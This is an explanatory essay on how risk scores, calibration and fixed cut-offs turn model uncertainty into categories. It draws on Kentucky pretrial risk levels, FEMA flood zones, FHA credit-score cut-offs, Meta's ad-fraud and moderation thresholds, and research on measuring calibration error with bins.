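# How sorting model uncertainty into fixed categories hides error and shifts responsibility

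## Scores, calibration and cut-offs: what the terms mean

Statistical models estimate how likely it is that a river will flood a house, a borrower will stop paying, or a person released from jail will miss a court date. The people affected usually see a category, such as "high risk", rather than the estimate, and what happens to them next depends on that category.

From March 2011 to June 2013, Kentucky court employees known as pretrial officers interviewed people after their arrest and filled in a checklist of yes-or-no questions, such as whether the defendant had missed a court date before or had another case pending. The answers added up to a total between 0 and 24 points. A total of 0 to 5 meant a "low" risk that the defendant would miss court or face a new arrest before trial, 6 to 13 meant "moderate", and 14 to 24 meant "high". The officer then telephoned a judge, who set bail within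 a few minutes. *The Hidden Effects of Algorithmic Recommendations* (Albright, 2025) explains that officers told judges the level but not the points. A judge therefore heard "moderate" for a defendant with 6 points and for one with 13, but "high" for one with 14.

The chain runs from data to model, score, cut-off, category and action. The data are the answers on the checklist, and the model is the rule that turns them into a number, the **score**. In many systems the score is an estimated probability of some event. A **cut-off**, or threshold, is the score at which a case passes from one category to the next. Kentucky had cut-offs at 6 and 14. A **category** is a named range of scores that an organisation treats alike, and ordered categories are also called tiers or levels. In June 2011 a new state law tied recommended actions to Kentucky's levels, advising judges to release low-risk and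 moderate-risk defendants without requiring money. Albright separates this kind of recommendation from the prediction it is based on, because the same predictions are compatible with many different recommendations.

Categories are useful for many decisions. Rossellini, Soloff and colleagues (2025) point out in *Can a calibration metric be both testable and actionable?* that a doctor rarely needs to tell a 73% risk from a 74% risk, but does need to know whether a patient has passed the 80% mark that might call for immediate attention. Similarly, an airline must either cancel a flight or let it go, so it needs a cut-off. But setting a cut-off does not correct errors in the estimates on either side of it.

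### Calibration, ranking and accuracy

A model has good **calibration** when its stated probabilities agree with what happens. Of the cases that receive a score of 20%, about 20% should turn out positive, where "positive" means only that the event occurred (a default or a flood, so rarely good news). Rossellini and colleagues give the formal version. Let X stand for the data about a case, f(X) for the score, between 0 and 1, and Y for the outcome, which is 1 if the event happens and 0 if it does not. The model is perfectly calibrated if

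E[Y | f(X)] = f(X)

The left side is the average outcome among all cases that share a score. For a yes-or-no event, this is the proportion of those cases in which the event happened. The definition concerns groups of cases, so a single outcome cannot show that a score is miscalibrated. If a house given a 1% chance of flooding this year floods in March, the 1% may still have been right.

Calibration error measures how far stated probabilities are from observed frequencies. A popular version, expected calibration error, is the average size of the gap at each score over all cases, whether the score is too high or too low: E|E[Y | f(X)] − f(X)|.

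Calibration is easy to confuse with **ranking**, which is how well the scores put riskier cases above safer ones, and with **accuracy**, which is the proportion of yes-or-no predictions that are correct. To see the difference, suppose 300 people take out loans, in three groups of 100, and three models score them.

| Group | Defaults per 100 | Calibrated model | Every score halved | Same score for all |
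|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | 10 | 10% | 5% | 30% |
| Second | 20 | 20% | 10% | 30% |
| Third | 60 | 60% | 30% | 30% |

Halving every score does not change the order of the borrowers, so a lender who only wanted to find the riskiest hundred would do equally well with either set of scores. But the halved scores are 5%, 10% and 30% where the true rates are 10%, 20% and 60%, an average gap of 15 percentage points. Pooling the groups before measuring can shrink that gap but cannot enlarge it. The error affects lending decisions once there is a cut-off. A lender who refuses everyone scored at 50% or above turns away the third group under the calibrated model and nobody under the halved one.

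A lender could correct the decisions by moving the cut-off to 25%, but only if it knew about the halving and was free to move the cut-off. If a regulation fixes the cut-off at a particular probability, good ranking does not help much when the probabilities are wrong.

The last column has the opposite fault. Ninety of the 300 borrowers default, so a model that gives everyone a 30% risk is perfectly calibrated but can't distinguish one borrower from another. Rossellini and colleagues construct a starker case, in which an event happens 75% of the time and the model always forecasts 75%. The forecast is perfectly calibrated, even though the model could have predicted every outcome with certainty from data it didn't use.

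Accuracy cannot be used to distinguish these faults. At a 50% cut-off, the halved scores and the constant scores both yield a prediction of no default for every borrower, which is correct for 210 of the 300, or 70%. The calibrated model is correct for 77%. The identical 70% figures hide the fact that the halved scores rank borrowers well but are wrong as probabilities, while the constant scores are correct on average but don't rank borrowers at all.

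Some scores are not probabilities. A Kentucky total of 13 points does not mean a 13% chance of anything, and Albright notes that the levels convey only relative risk: a "moderate" case has a higher predicted probability of misconduct than a "low" one, but that probability is unknown. Nobody can check the calibration of such a tool until they attach a probability to each total or level. Without those probabilities, outcomes cannot show that the label "moderate" is wrong.

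### The two ways of being wrong

Even when scores are perfectly calibrated, acting on a cut-off leads to errors. A **false positive** is acting on a case that did not need it, such as refusing a borrower who would have repaid or jailing a defendant who would have come to court. A **false negative** is failing to act on a case that did.

In the loan example, a lender who uses the calibrated model and refuses everyone at 50% or above makes 40 false positives, who are the people in the third group who would have repaid. The lender also makes 30 false negatives, who are the defaulters in the other two groups. If the lender lowers the cut-off to 15%, it refuses the second group as well, so false negatives fall to 10 and false positives rise to 120. Moving the cut-off trades one kind of error for the other, and how good the trade is depends on how much harm each error does and who bears it.

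### Uncertainty about the score itself

A score of 30% expresses uncertainty about whether the borrower will default. **Model uncertainty** is uncertainty about whether 30% is the right score. Suppose two models have been equally accurate on past loans. Both give one applicant 30%, but for a second applicant, one gives 15% and the other 45%. The average is 30% for both applicants, but the second applicant's score deserves much less trust. If the lender's cut-off is 40%, the decision on the second applicant depends on which model the lender uses.

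Such doubt can come from small samples. *Flood Risk Mapping and the Distributional Impacts of Climate Information* (Weill, 2023) describes this problem for floods, where rare events leave few records from which to estimate their probability. If each year is independent of the last, a place with a 1% annual chance of flooding has about a 60% chance of staying dry for fifty years, and a place with double the risk still has about a 36% chance. A record of fifty dry years is therefore weak evidence of which risk a place faces. Researchers can now compare the government's flood model with an independent one built by the First Street Foundation.

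In consumer credit, scores for the same person routinely differ. The US Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB) says in *What is my credit score?* that there is no single credit score, because lenders use different formulas and a person's score can vary from one lender to the next. This is a loose example of disagreement, since two formulas may aim at slightly different things, but the applicant still receives one answer from each lender.

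### Four systems

The US Federal Emergency Management Agency (FEMA) publishes flood maps that sort most properties in the country into zones. FEMA's *Flood Zones* defines the high-risk area as the land that would go under water in a flood with a 1% chance of being equalled or exceeded in any given year. This is called the "100-year flood", a name that obscures the 26% chance of at least one such flood during a 30-year mortgage. Land between the limits of the 1% flood and the 0.2% flood is a moderate-hazard area, labelled Zone B or shaded Zone X. Land beyond the limit of the 0.2% flood is the area of minimal hazard, labelled Zone C or unshaded Zone X.

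In communities that take part in the federal flood insurance programme, owners inside the 1% line who have a government-backed mortgage must buy flood insurance, and local planners often restrict building there. The programme's premiums used to depend on the zone and the height of the building; other factors now count too, according to FloodSmart's *What are Flood Zones and Maps?*, the programme's guide for the public. Weill notes that the mapmakers could in principle have drawn their lines at any probability.

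The zones depend on more than probability. According to LSU Law's *Flood Map Zones* (2017), Zones B, C and X include land where the 100-year flood would spread in a sheet averaging less than a foot deep, and land that levees protect from that flood. Zone D is unusual among risk categories because it covers places where flooding is possible but nobody has analysed the hazard. FloodSmart calls the risk there "undetermined".

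**Consumer credit scores.** The CFPB's *What is a credit score?* defines a credit score as a prediction of credit behaviour, such as how likely a person is to repay a loan on time. FICO scores run from 300 to 850, and a lower score means a greater risk of default, the reverse of the other scores here.

The Federal Housing Administration (FHA), which insures mortgages, has two cut-offs on this scale. Its parent department, HUD, introduced them in a 2010 rule, *Federal Housing Administration Risk Management Initiatives*. Borrowers below 500 cannot get an FHA-insured loan. Those from 500 to 579 can borrow at most 90% of the home's value, and those at 580 or above can typically borrow 96.5% of it when they buy. A mortgage lender's guide, Lower's *What Credit Score Do You Need for an FHA Loan?*, gives the same cut-offs for 2026. When the three national credit bureaus give an applicant different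 scores, the rule uses the middle one. An applicant with scores of 560, 585 and 640 is treated as a 585 and clears the upper cut-off, and the 80-point spread is ignored.

Many private lenders used a higher minimum, 620. Fannie Mae, which buys mortgages from lenders, had the same minimum in its automated underwriting system until 16 November 2025, when it dropped the requirement for new loan files. Freddie Mac, its counterpart, had made a similar change earlier that year, as WTOP reported in *Fannie Mae Drops Minimum FICO Score Requirement* (2025). Fannie Mae still has a cut-off, but it is now a minimum risk standard based on the system's own assessment of the borrower's credit, according to *Desktop Underwriter/Desktop Originator Release Notes DU Version 12.0 November Update* (2025). Borrowers can therefore no longer compare their scores with one familiar number.

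Kentucky's pretrial agency built its own checklist by fitting a regression, a standard statistical method, to its court records. Most of the questions were about criminal history. After the June 2011 law, a judge could override the recommendation to release by giving a reason as short as "flight risk". High-risk cases carried no recommendation. Albright uses the 2011 change to separate the effects of advice and prediction, and finds that the advice by itself altered judges' decisions.

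Before advertisers bid in Facebook and Instagram's automated auctions, Meta's systems estimate the probability that each one is committing fraud. Meta bans an advertiser only if that probability is at least 95%, according to internal documents that Reuters described in November 2025 (the investigation is available on the Pulitzer Prizes' page *Jeff Horwitz and Engen Tham of Reuters*). Likely fraudsters who fall below 95% keep advertising but pay more to win an auction. A Meta spokesman said that the documents gave a selective view of the company's approach, and that the higher prices were meant to reduce scam advertising by making suspicious advertisers less competitive.

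These systems differ widely, and some of them don't use machine learning. The flood heights on FEMA's maps come from hydraulic analyses, which calculate how water moves, and a clerk could have added up Kentucky's points by hand. But they all turn a score into a category in the same way: somebody sets a cut-off, and a case just below it is treated differently from a case that just reaches it.

These definitions leave practical questions open. Who chooses the cut-off, and whose losses do they count? How wrong can the scores become before someone who sees only the categories notices? What does a label leave out when good models disagree about a case, or when the decision itself prevents anyone from learning the outcome? What do homeowners and judges take a label to mean, and why do labels stay in force after the evidence has changed? Who is responsible for the mistake when an official has followed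 the category? Developers and regulators of AI models now face similar questions about how to convey a model's uncertainty about its output to the person who has to check it, and how much an overseer can learn about the model itself from a fixed risk level.

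## How a cut-off is chosen: content moderation and the cost of each error

The standard way to choose a cut-off is to compare how much harm each of the two kinds of error does. Rothblum and Yona (2022), in *Decision-Making under Miscalibration*, trace the method to a 1975 paper on medical treatment by Pauker and Kassirer, but it works for any yes-or-no decision.

Suppose a platform must decide whether to ban an advertiser, and a calibrated model gives a probability p that the advertiser is a fraudster. Let c_FP be the cost of banning an honest advertiser and c_FN the cost of leaving a fraudster alone. A ban is a mistake only if the advertiser is honest, which has probability 1 − p, so the expected cost of banning is (1 − p) × c_FP. Doing nothing is a mistake only if the advertiser is a fraudster, so its expected cost is p × c_FN. Banning is at least as good as doing nothing when

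(1 − p) × c_FP ≤ p × c_FN

which rearranges to

p ≥ c_FP / (c_FP + c_FN)

The right-hand side is the cut-off, and it depends only on how bad a wrongful ban is relative to a missed fraudster. If the two errors are equally bad, the platform should ban an account once the probability of fraud reaches 50%. If a wrongful ban is four times as bad, the platform should wait until the probability reaches 80%.

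In medicine, by contrast, missing a case is often worse than a false alarm. Rothblum and Yona quote a numerical example about colorectal cancer that assigns a loss of 100 to missing a cancer, 11 to finding one, and 1 to an unnecessary procedure. Acting on a real cancer therefore reduces the loss by 89, while acting on a healthy patient adds 1, so the cut-off is a 1/90 probability of cancer, or about 1.1%. The procedure is worth doing even for patients who just reach the cut-off, although nearly all of them are healthy.

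Anyone who knows a cut-off t can also use the rule to work out the cost ratio that would justify it, t / (1 − t).

| Cut-off | How bad acting wrongly is, compared with failing to act |
|---|---|
| 1% | 1/99 as bad |
| 20% | 1/4 as bad |
| 50% | equally bad |
| 80% | 4 times as bad |
| 95% | 19 times as bad |
| 99% | 99 times as bad |

The ratio rises steeply at high cut-offs, so moving from 95% to 99% multiplies the weight on wrongful bans by about five.

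Inferring the cost ratio from the cut-off depends on calibration. Suppose that only 80% of the advertisers who score 95% are really fraudsters. The written cut-off is still 95%, but among the advertisers who just reach it, the platform bans one honest business for every four fraudsters. In practice it applies a ratio of 4 to 1, which nobody chose. If the scores instead understate the risk and 99% of these advertisers are fraudsters, the ratio in practice is 99 to 1.

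If someone has measured the error in a model's scores, the decision-maker can correct for it simply by moving the cut-off. *Net benefit, calibration, threshold selection, and training objectives for algorithmic fairness* (Pfohl, Xu and colleagues, 2022) shows that the cut-off should be the score at which the event actually happens as often as the cost rule requires. In the advertising example, that score might be 99%. For the lender in the previous section whose model halved every score, it is 25% instead of 50%. This correction requires reliable data on outcomes, which a platform may not have for advertisers it has already banned.

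### Meta's rules for suspected fraudsters

The best-documented recent example of a high cut-off is Meta's 95% rule for banning advertisers, which Reuters reported in articles that the Pulitzer Prizes republish. If the fraud scores are calibrated, 94 of every 100 advertisers who score 94% are fraudsters, yet the rule bans none of the 100. The cut-off implies that a wrongful ban is 19 times as bad as a missed fraudster. Reuters doesn't report how often advertisers who score 95% turn out to be fraudulent, so the ratio in practice could be quite different.

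Meta called the documents selective. In a fuller statement, included in Platformer's *Meta has a scam problem*, the company said the documents focused on its efforts to assess the scale of the problem and left out the full range of its responses. Reuters reports no specific reply from Meta about the 95% rule.

In 2024, Meta began adding a surcharge, which its staff call a "penalty bid", for likely fraudsters who fall below the cut-off. Beijing Tengze Technology, one of Meta's 200 largest advertisers, paid it after Meta found that more than half of the company's ads broke Meta's rules on deceptive practices. Meta told Reuters that it later cut ties with the company.

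A surcharge can make a high cut-off for bans more reasonable, because it gives the platform an option between banning an advertiser and doing nothing. If a wrongful ban is nine times as bad as a missed fraudster, the cut-off is 90%. If the surcharge halves the damage a fraudster does and costs an honest advertiser very little, a ban prevents only the remaining half. The ratio then doubles to 18 to 1, and the cut-off rises to almost 95%.

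It is uncertain whether penalty bids work that well. Meta spokesman Andy Stone said that in the months after their introduction, tests showed fewer scam reports and slightly lower overall advertising revenue. But in 2023 Meta's own safety staff estimated that the company ignored or wrongly rejected 96% of the roughly 100,000 valid reports of scam messages that users filed each week, so Platformer doubted that a fall in reports was very good news.

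Penalty bids also let Meta earn more from each scam ad it sells, which offsets part of the revenue it loses. Santa Clara County, California, sued Meta in May 2026. Its *Complaint for Violations of the False Advertising Law* (2026) alleges that scam advertisers in the auctions push up prices for legitimate businesses. Stanciuc's *Rhode Island sues Meta, alleging it profits from scam ads* (2026) reports that Rhode Island followed with a lawsuit on 22 October, alleging that Meta charged some suspected fraudsters more instead of blocking them. Both complaints draw on the Reuters articles, so they do not independently confirm these points.

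According to a February 2025 document described by Reuters, Meta barred the team that vets suspicious advertisers from taking actions that would cost the company more than 0.15% of its total revenue in the first half of that year. That was about $135 million out of $90 billion. According to another document, "higher risk" scam ads brought in about $7 billion a year, or $3.5 billion in six months. If strictly enforced, the limit would have let the team give up less than 4% of that scam-ad revenue.

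Stone said that the 0.15% came from a revenue projection and was not a hard limit. Other documents give this reply some support. They show Meta aiming to cut the share of its revenue from scams, illegal gambling and prohibited goods from 10.1% to 7.3% by the end of 2025, a far larger change than 0.15%. Under a strict limit, Meta could meet that target only if legitimate advertisers took over most of the vacated ad space. County of Santa Clara nevertheless treats the limit as company policy.

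If a revenue limit of this kind does bind, it changes what the cut-off means. The cost rule does not count losing a fraudster's money as a cost. But the manager who oversaw the work noted that the limit covered revenue from scam ads as well as from "benign" ads blocked by mistake, so correct bans used up the same budget as wrongful ones.

A made-up example shows how much lost revenue could raise the cut-off for a ban. Suppose a platform counts a missed fraudster as 1 unit of harm and a wrongful ban as 3, which gives a cut-off of 75%. Now suppose it also counts the revenue it loses with every ban, which it values at 0.8 units. A correct ban then gains only 0.2 units and a wrongful ban loses 3.8, a ratio of 19 to 1, so the cut-off rises to 95%.

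A platform could choose a 95% cut-off because it wants to protect honest businesses, has an effective milder penalty, or wants to keep the ad revenue. "95% certain" sounds like a standard of proof, and an outsider who sees only that number cannot tell which reason led to it. The Reuters documents suggest that revenue mattered. One compared regulatory fines with the $3.5 billion that Meta earned every six months from scam ads carrying "higher legal risk", and said that Meta's leadership had decided to act only in response to impending regulation. Stone denied that this was company policy.

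A second set of cut-offs depends on how many flags or strikes an advertiser has already received. Under a 2024 document, Meta would block a small advertiser only after flagging it at least eight times for promoting financial fraud. According to other documents, some bigger spenders, known internally as "High Value Accounts", could collect more than 500 strikes and stay active. Reuters reports no specific reply from Meta on this point either.

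Pfohl and colleagues explain why such a gap needs a justification. If a score is calibrated within each group, and each kind of error is equally harmful in both groups, then the same cut-off is best for both. Their result is about predicted risks of disease, but it applies here too. One possible defence is that large advertisers run many more ads, and the reported figures are counts of flags, not rates. Eight flags on 100 ads is 8%, while 500 on 100,000 is 0.5%. The other explanation is that Meta was more concerned about losing a large customer. The name "High Value Accounts" fits the second explanation better, though it doesn't rule out the first.

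Rob Leathern, a former Meta executive who led its business integrity operations, has suggested that Meta measure how often each partner agency's ads break the rules and drop the agencies that stay above a threshold (Lazarus, 2025, *Former Meta integrity chief says new report reveals 'disappointing' ad fraud epidemic*). This cut-off would apply to the observed rate of violations instead of predicted fraud, so it would not depend on how well a score is calibrated.

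A platform can also reduce errors without moving a cut-off. Meta found that requiring advertisers to verify their identity in markets such as Taiwan cut scam ads there by as much as 29%, although many of the blocked ads ran elsewhere. It now wants verified advertisers to bring in 90% of its advertising revenue by the end of 2026, up from 70%, according to The Record.

### Removing posts: more confidence, fewer removals

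In January 2025 Meta's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, announced that the company's automated filters would "require much higher confidence before taking down content", according to Tech Policy Press's transcript. The filters would focus on illegal material and the most serious violations, and Meta would wait for someone to report a post before acting on lesser violations.

Zuckerberg's stated reason was that the filters were removing a lot of posts they should have left alone. Treating serious and minor violations differently fits the cost rule. Missing a post that recruits for terrorism does more harm than missing an insult, so the cut-off for removing terrorist recruitment should be lower.

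Early results showed the expected trade-off. Meta said it had halved its enforcement mistakes, but the prevalence of violent and graphic content on Facebook rose from 0.06–0.07% at the end of 2024 to 0.09% in the first quarter of 2025, according to Engadget's *Facebook sees rise in violent content and harassment after policy changes*. Meta attributed the rise partly to people sharing more of this content and partly to its efforts to make fewer mistakes. By August, Meta said in its *Integrity Reports, Second Quarter 2025* (2025) that US enforcement mistakes had fallen by more than 75%.

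Mistakes can fall even if the filters haven't improved. When the lender in the previous section raises its cut-off from 15% to 50%, the share of refusals that are correct rises from 40% to 60%, although the model is the same and the lender misses three times as many defaulters. Social Media Today made a similar objection to Meta's figures, arguing that the company was leaving up posts its systems could detect and presenting this as a success.

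A moderation system's **precision** is the share of its enforcement actions that are correct. Meta first published a worldwide figure in its *Integrity Reports, Third Quarter 2025* (2025), when precision was about 90% on Facebook. Meta's *Community Standards Enforcement Report* (2026) gives averages for the first half of 2026 of around 91% on Facebook and 92% on Instagram, so roughly one in eleven enforcement actions on Facebook was a mistake.

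The company has also described its errors in a way that makes them look much rarer. In its *Integrity Reports, H1 2026* (2026), Meta says it wrongly removed less than 0.1% of the hundreds of billions of posts and other items that people produced in one quarter. This figure divides the mistakes by everything posted, most of which was never at risk of removal. Even so, 0.1% of a hundred billion items is a hundred million. Meta acknowledges on the same page that the number of false positives more than doubled in the fourth quarter of 2025, while the rate of mistakes was otherwise consistent.

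No single cost ratio applies to all of Meta's removals, because they combine many policies, several systems and human decisions. If one calibrated model made every removal, precision would equal the average score of the removed posts. A precision of 91% would then require a cut-off of 91% or lower, which implies a cost ratio of at most about 10 to 1.

The figures also depend on human judgement. Meta explains on its page about the precision metric that people label samples of its enforcement decisions and sometimes make mistakes. Two people may review the same sample, with a third to settle disagreements. The published range reflects "a 95% confidence window", which describes the sampling error in the estimate and is unrelated to the 95% cut-off for advertisers.

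### What European law makes platforms publish

The EU's Digital Services Act, a 2022 law on online services, requires platforms to report what their automated moderation tools are for, indicators of the tools' accuracy and possible rate of error, and any safeguards. The largest platforms must report every six months and break down the accuracy indicators by official EU language. The breakdown is useful because a filter that works well in English may do badly in Maltese, and an average over all users would hardly show it.

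Meta's August 2025 report on Facebook under the Act also lists orders from national authorities to act against illegal content (Meta, 2025). From 2026 the company switched its own global enforcement reports from quarterly to half-yearly, partly to match the Act's timetable.

The law does not require a platform to publish its cut-offs, and it does not specify what counts as an error rate. Meta's "less than 0.1%" and its 9% of mistaken actions are both error rates, but neither includes the harmful posts that stayed up. A regulator who wants to know whether a platform has become better at moderation or just more reluctant to remove posts needs the false positives and false negatives at several cut-offs, measured on the same sample of posts. Even these figures would not show how often equally accurate models disagree about a post.

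### Cut-offs from capacity, quotas and convention

Many organisations choose a cut-off without estimating any costs, probably most often because they have limited staff. If a team can review 1,000 posts a day, the practical cut-off is the score of the 1,000th riskiest post. Suppose that is 62% on a quiet Monday and 78% after a surge of spam on Thursday. A post with a score of 70% gets a review on Monday but not on Thursday, although it is equally risky on both days. The cost ratio implied by the cut-off more than doubles, from 1.6 to 3.5, only because the queue is longer.

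Reuters found a queue of this sort at Meta. When automated systems flag an ad from one of the company's main Chinese agency partners, the ad stays up until a person has reviewed it. If the staff are busy, the review can take days or never happen. According to one internal document, the delay gave scammers enough time to reach a very large audience.

Other organisations, such as a tax office that audits the riskiest 2% of returns, act on a fixed share of cases. Both methods keep the workload predictable, and they work as long as the ranking is good, even if the probabilities are wrong. But the category then has no fixed meaning. The riskiest 2% of returns may be mostly fraudulent one year and almost all honest the next, and the tax office will call them "high risk" in both years.

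Cut-offs also come from convention. Software often defaults to 50%, which minimises the total number of mistakes but is the best choice only when both kinds of error are equally harmful. Medical guidelines recommend thresholds too. Pfohl and colleagues assume that the guideline thresholds for prescribing statins, which lower cholesterol, reflect how doctors should weigh benefits against harms. That is reasonable when a guideline committee has weighed them, but people can also keep using a threshold simply because everyone else does.

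The 1% line on US flood maps is a good example of a cut-off that shouldn't be used to infer how much worse one error is than the other. The line marks a 1% chance of flooding per year, which would imply that failing to act before a flood is 99 times as bad as acting unnecessarily. Over a 30-year mortgage, the same line marks a 26% chance, which would imply a ratio of less than 3 to 1, and the map doesn't indicate which period to use.

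The costs of errors also vary too much for a single ratio. A mistake about who must buy insurance has a different cost from a mistake about where to restrict building, and the line does not depend on what a house is worth. It is also unclear what would count as a false positive, since buying insurance for a house that never floods is not a mistake, just as buying fire insurance for a house that never burns down is not. The line does give lenders, insurers and planners a common standard, though it has large consequences for the owners on either side.

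### When the score is known to be wrong

Pfohl and colleagues' correction works when an organisation knows how far the scores are off and in which direction. Often it knows only that the scores could be wrong by some amount. Rothblum and Yona study this case. They measure a cut-off's regret, meaning how much worse it performs than the best cut-off in hindsight, and look for the cut-off with the smallest worst-case regret.

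Suppose a platform has deliberately chosen a ratio of 19 to 1, and so a cut-off of 95%, but its scores may be wrong by up to 8 percentage points in either direction. Among advertisers who score 95%, the true share of fraudsters is then between 87% and 100%. If the platform bans them and the true share is 87%, it has acted on a group 8 points below the level that justifies a ban. If it spares them and the true share is 100%, it has failed to act on a group 5 points above that level. The first mistake can be bigger because no probability exceeds 100%. At a score of 98%, the true share is between 90% and 100%, so either mistake would be at most 5 points. The best cut-off for limiting the worst case is therefore 98%.

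To state the general result, let t be the cut-off from the cost rule and α the largest possible calibration error at any score.

| Cut-off from the cost rule | Adjusted cut-off |
|---|---|
| Below α/2 | Act in every case |
| From α/2 to α | 2t − α |
| From α to 1 − α | t, unchanged |
| From 1 − α to 1 − α/2 | 2t − (1 − α) |
| Above 1 − α/2 | Never act |

Cut-offs in the middle stay where they are, because the score could be too high or too low by the same amount. Extreme cut-offs move further from the middle, which makes the less harmful error more likely. With a possible error of 8 percentage points, a doctor whose cut-off was 5% should start treating at 2%, while the platform should ban fewer people. If the possible error reaches 10 points, the platform's cut-off rises to 100% and it should ban nobody based on the score alone. The error was 15 points in the earlier example, where advertisers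 scored at 95% were fraudulent only 80% of the time.

Sometimes we know only a limit on the average calibration error. The cut-off then rises even further, because most of the error could fall on the few cases near it. A 95% cut-off rises to 100% once the average error could exceed about 5.3 percentage points.

Preparing for the worst case can make decisions worse, as Rothblum and Yona found when they tested their rule on data from 2,159 patients with traumatic brain injury. Their model predicted who would die within six months. When they trained it on few patients, the adjusted cut-offs led to better decisions than the ordinary ones. With more training data, the scores improved, and assuming a large error did more harm than good. For a model that was already well calibrated, adjusting for the largest error at any score often made decisions worse, while adjusting for the average error improved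 them slightly.

The adjustment helped most with patients who had lacked oxygen before or at admission, for whom the scores were much less reliable. At some cut-offs, doctors who followed the scores for these patients would have done worse than if they had ignored the model and treated everyone alike. Assuming an average error of 20 points effectively removed this harm. But the model was well calibrated overall, so doctors would have had to check calibration separately for these patients to know that they needed such a large allowance.

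## How grouping scores hides calibration error

The brain-injury model was well calibrated across all patients but unreliable for one group. A risk category can hide errors in a similar way when scores that are too high offset scores that are too low.

Suppose a court's "moderate" category contains two groups of 100 defendants, and each defendant's score is the estimated probability that they will miss a court date.

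| Group | Score | Missed court, per 100 |
|---|---|---|
| First | 12% | 22 |
| Second | 28% | 18 |
| Whole category | 20% on average | 20 |

Every score in the category is off by ten percentage points, but the category looks perfectly calibrated because the average score is 20% and 20% of the defendants miss court. The ranking is also backwards, since the group with the lower score misses court more often.

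The errors matter once someone acts on the scores. Suppose the court can assign caseworkers to defendants. Assigning one needlessly is a loss of 1 unit, and not assigning one to someone who then misses court is a loss of 4. These losses put the cut-off at 20%, so the court assigns caseworkers to the second group. It makes 82 false positives and 22 false negatives, for a total loss of 82 + 4 × 22 = 170. The total would have been 160 if the court had assigned no caseworkers, and 150 if it had assigned them only to the first group.

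If the court instead treats all 200 defendants alike and describes each as a 20% risk, the bad scores do no harm. Grouping hides the model's errors, but it also replaces both groups' scores with a more accurate estimate, because 20% is only two percentage points from each group's true risk.

### Why grouping never raises the true error

Let f be the model and f_B the version of it that gives every case the average score in its category. Kumar, Liang and Ma (2019), in *Verified Uncertainty Calibration*, proved that

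CE(f_B) ≤ CE(f)

where CE stands for calibration error. They note that a theorem by Vaicenavicius and colleagues from the same year is similar.

The proof relies on Jensen's inequality. For a function whose graph is V-shaped or curves upwards, applying the function to an average never gives more than averaging the function's values. Here the function is the size of a gap, ignoring its sign. In the court example, the gaps between score and true rate are −10 and +10 points. Their average is 0, so the size of the average gap is 0, while the average size of the gaps is 10. In symbols, for any category I,

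|E[f(X) − Y | f(X) ∈ I]| ≤ E[ |f(X) − E[Y | f(X)]| | f(X) ∈ I ]

The left side is what an analyst measures from the category's averages, and the right side is the average error of the scores in that category. Since this holds in each category, it also holds for the total. Kumar and colleagues mostly use squared gaps, to which the same argument applies.

The two sides are equal when all the gaps in a category have the same sign, so grouping hides error only when a category contains gaps in both directions. For example, the lender's model that halved every score was too optimistic about every borrower. If the lender pools all 300 borrowers, the average score is 15% and 30% of them default, so the full 15-point error is still visible.

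Grouping scores can, in theory, hide large calibration errors. For any set of categories fixed in advance, Kumar and colleagues construct data with a grouped error of zero and a true error of at least 0.49, on a scale from 0 to 1. For example, suppose a category runs from 49% to 51%, with borrowers spread evenly across it. If everyone in the lower half defaults and nobody in the upper half does, the average score and the default rate are both 50%, but each score is about 50 points from the actual default rate among borrowers with that score. Real borrowers don't behave like this, but the example shows that agreement between a category's average score and its outcomes does not, on its own, limit the size of the errors inside it.

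Kumar and colleagues tested how much error grouping hides in practice, using an image-recognition network and ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs. The network guesses what each photo shows and gives a probability that the guess is right. They used 20,000 photos to recalibrate these probabilities with Platt scaling, a common method that passes the scores through a fitted curve. They used another 5,000 to divide the scores into groups with equal numbers of photos, or **bins**, and measured the calibration error on the remaining 25,000. With 15 bins, the number used in an influential earlier paper, the measured error was about 0.02. It rose as they added bins, and they concluded that the real error was at least twice the 15-bin figure. Results on a smaller image collection, CIFAR-10, were similar when they squared the gaps between probability and accuracy, but inconclusive when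 they did not.

### How many bins to use

Using more bins doesn't always measure calibration error more accurately, because chance produces larger gaps in smaller bins. Suppose a model correctly gives every case a 20% risk. In a bin of 2,500 cases, the predicted and observed rates will typically differ by about 0.6 percentage points by chance. In a bin of 25 cases, they will differ by about 6 points. An analyst who keeps splitting the same data will eventually measure a large error in a perfectly calibrated model.

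Nixon, Dusenberry and colleagues (2019), in *Measuring Calibration in Deep Learning*, described how overconfident and underconfident predictions cancel out in wide bins, while narrow bins give noisy estimates. They recommended bins with equal numbers of cases, which gave more stable rankings of recalibration methods when the number of bins changed.

Analysts can also subtract an estimate of the noise. If a bin holds m cases and the event happened in a fraction ŷ of them, chance adds roughly ŷ(1 − ŷ)/(m − 1) to the squared gap. Meteorologists devised this correction, and Kumar and colleagues proved that with it, the number of cases an analyst needs grows with the square root of the number of bins rather than in proportion to it.

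Kipnis (2026), in *Why Constants Matter in Distribution Testing*, calculates how many bins an analyst can use. The analysis covers models that forecast a continuous quantity, such as tomorrow's river level, by assigning probabilities across a range of possible values. If the forecasts are calibrated, the river stays below the forecast's 10% mark on one day in ten, lands between the 10% and 20% marks on another one in ten, and so on. The analyst divides this percentage scale into equal bins and checks whether each contains the expected share of outcomes.

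In Kipnis's example there are 5,000 results, and they bunch up and thin out in 50 waves along the scale. With 50 bins, each bin covers one complete wave, so the error cancels exactly and the forecasts look perfect. With thousands of bins, each holds only a result or two, and noise swamps the pattern. The largest number of bins that still gives a reliable test is

N_max = n²ε⁴ / (8 [Φ⁻¹(1 − R/2)]²)

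rounded down. Here n is the number of results, ε is the size of the error the analyst wants to detect, and R is the acceptable risk, meaning the chance of a false alarm plus the chance of missing a real error. Φ⁻¹ is the inverse of the cumulative normal distribution. With an error of about 0.127 and a risk of 10%, the limit is 303 bins of about 16 results each. Twice as much data would allow four times as many bins, but an analyst who wants to detect an error half as large can use only a sixteenth as many.

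The number of bins sometimes makes little difference. *Rethinking Post-Hoc Calibration in Semantic Segmentation* (2026) compares ways of calibrating models that label each part of an image. Going from 20 to 50 bins hardly changed the expected calibration error of most methods, and their ranking stayed the same. For the language model GPT-5.2, *Rescaling confidence* (2026) reports that the measured error differed by up to about 13% between 10 and 20 bins. But *Truthful Calibration Errors for Multi-Class Prediction* (Lu, Wu and colleagues, 2025) found that the ranking of image classifiers could reverse between 5 bins and 2,000. The stable results with 20 to 50 bins are therefore not very reassuring about public risk categories such as Kentucky's, which had only three levels.

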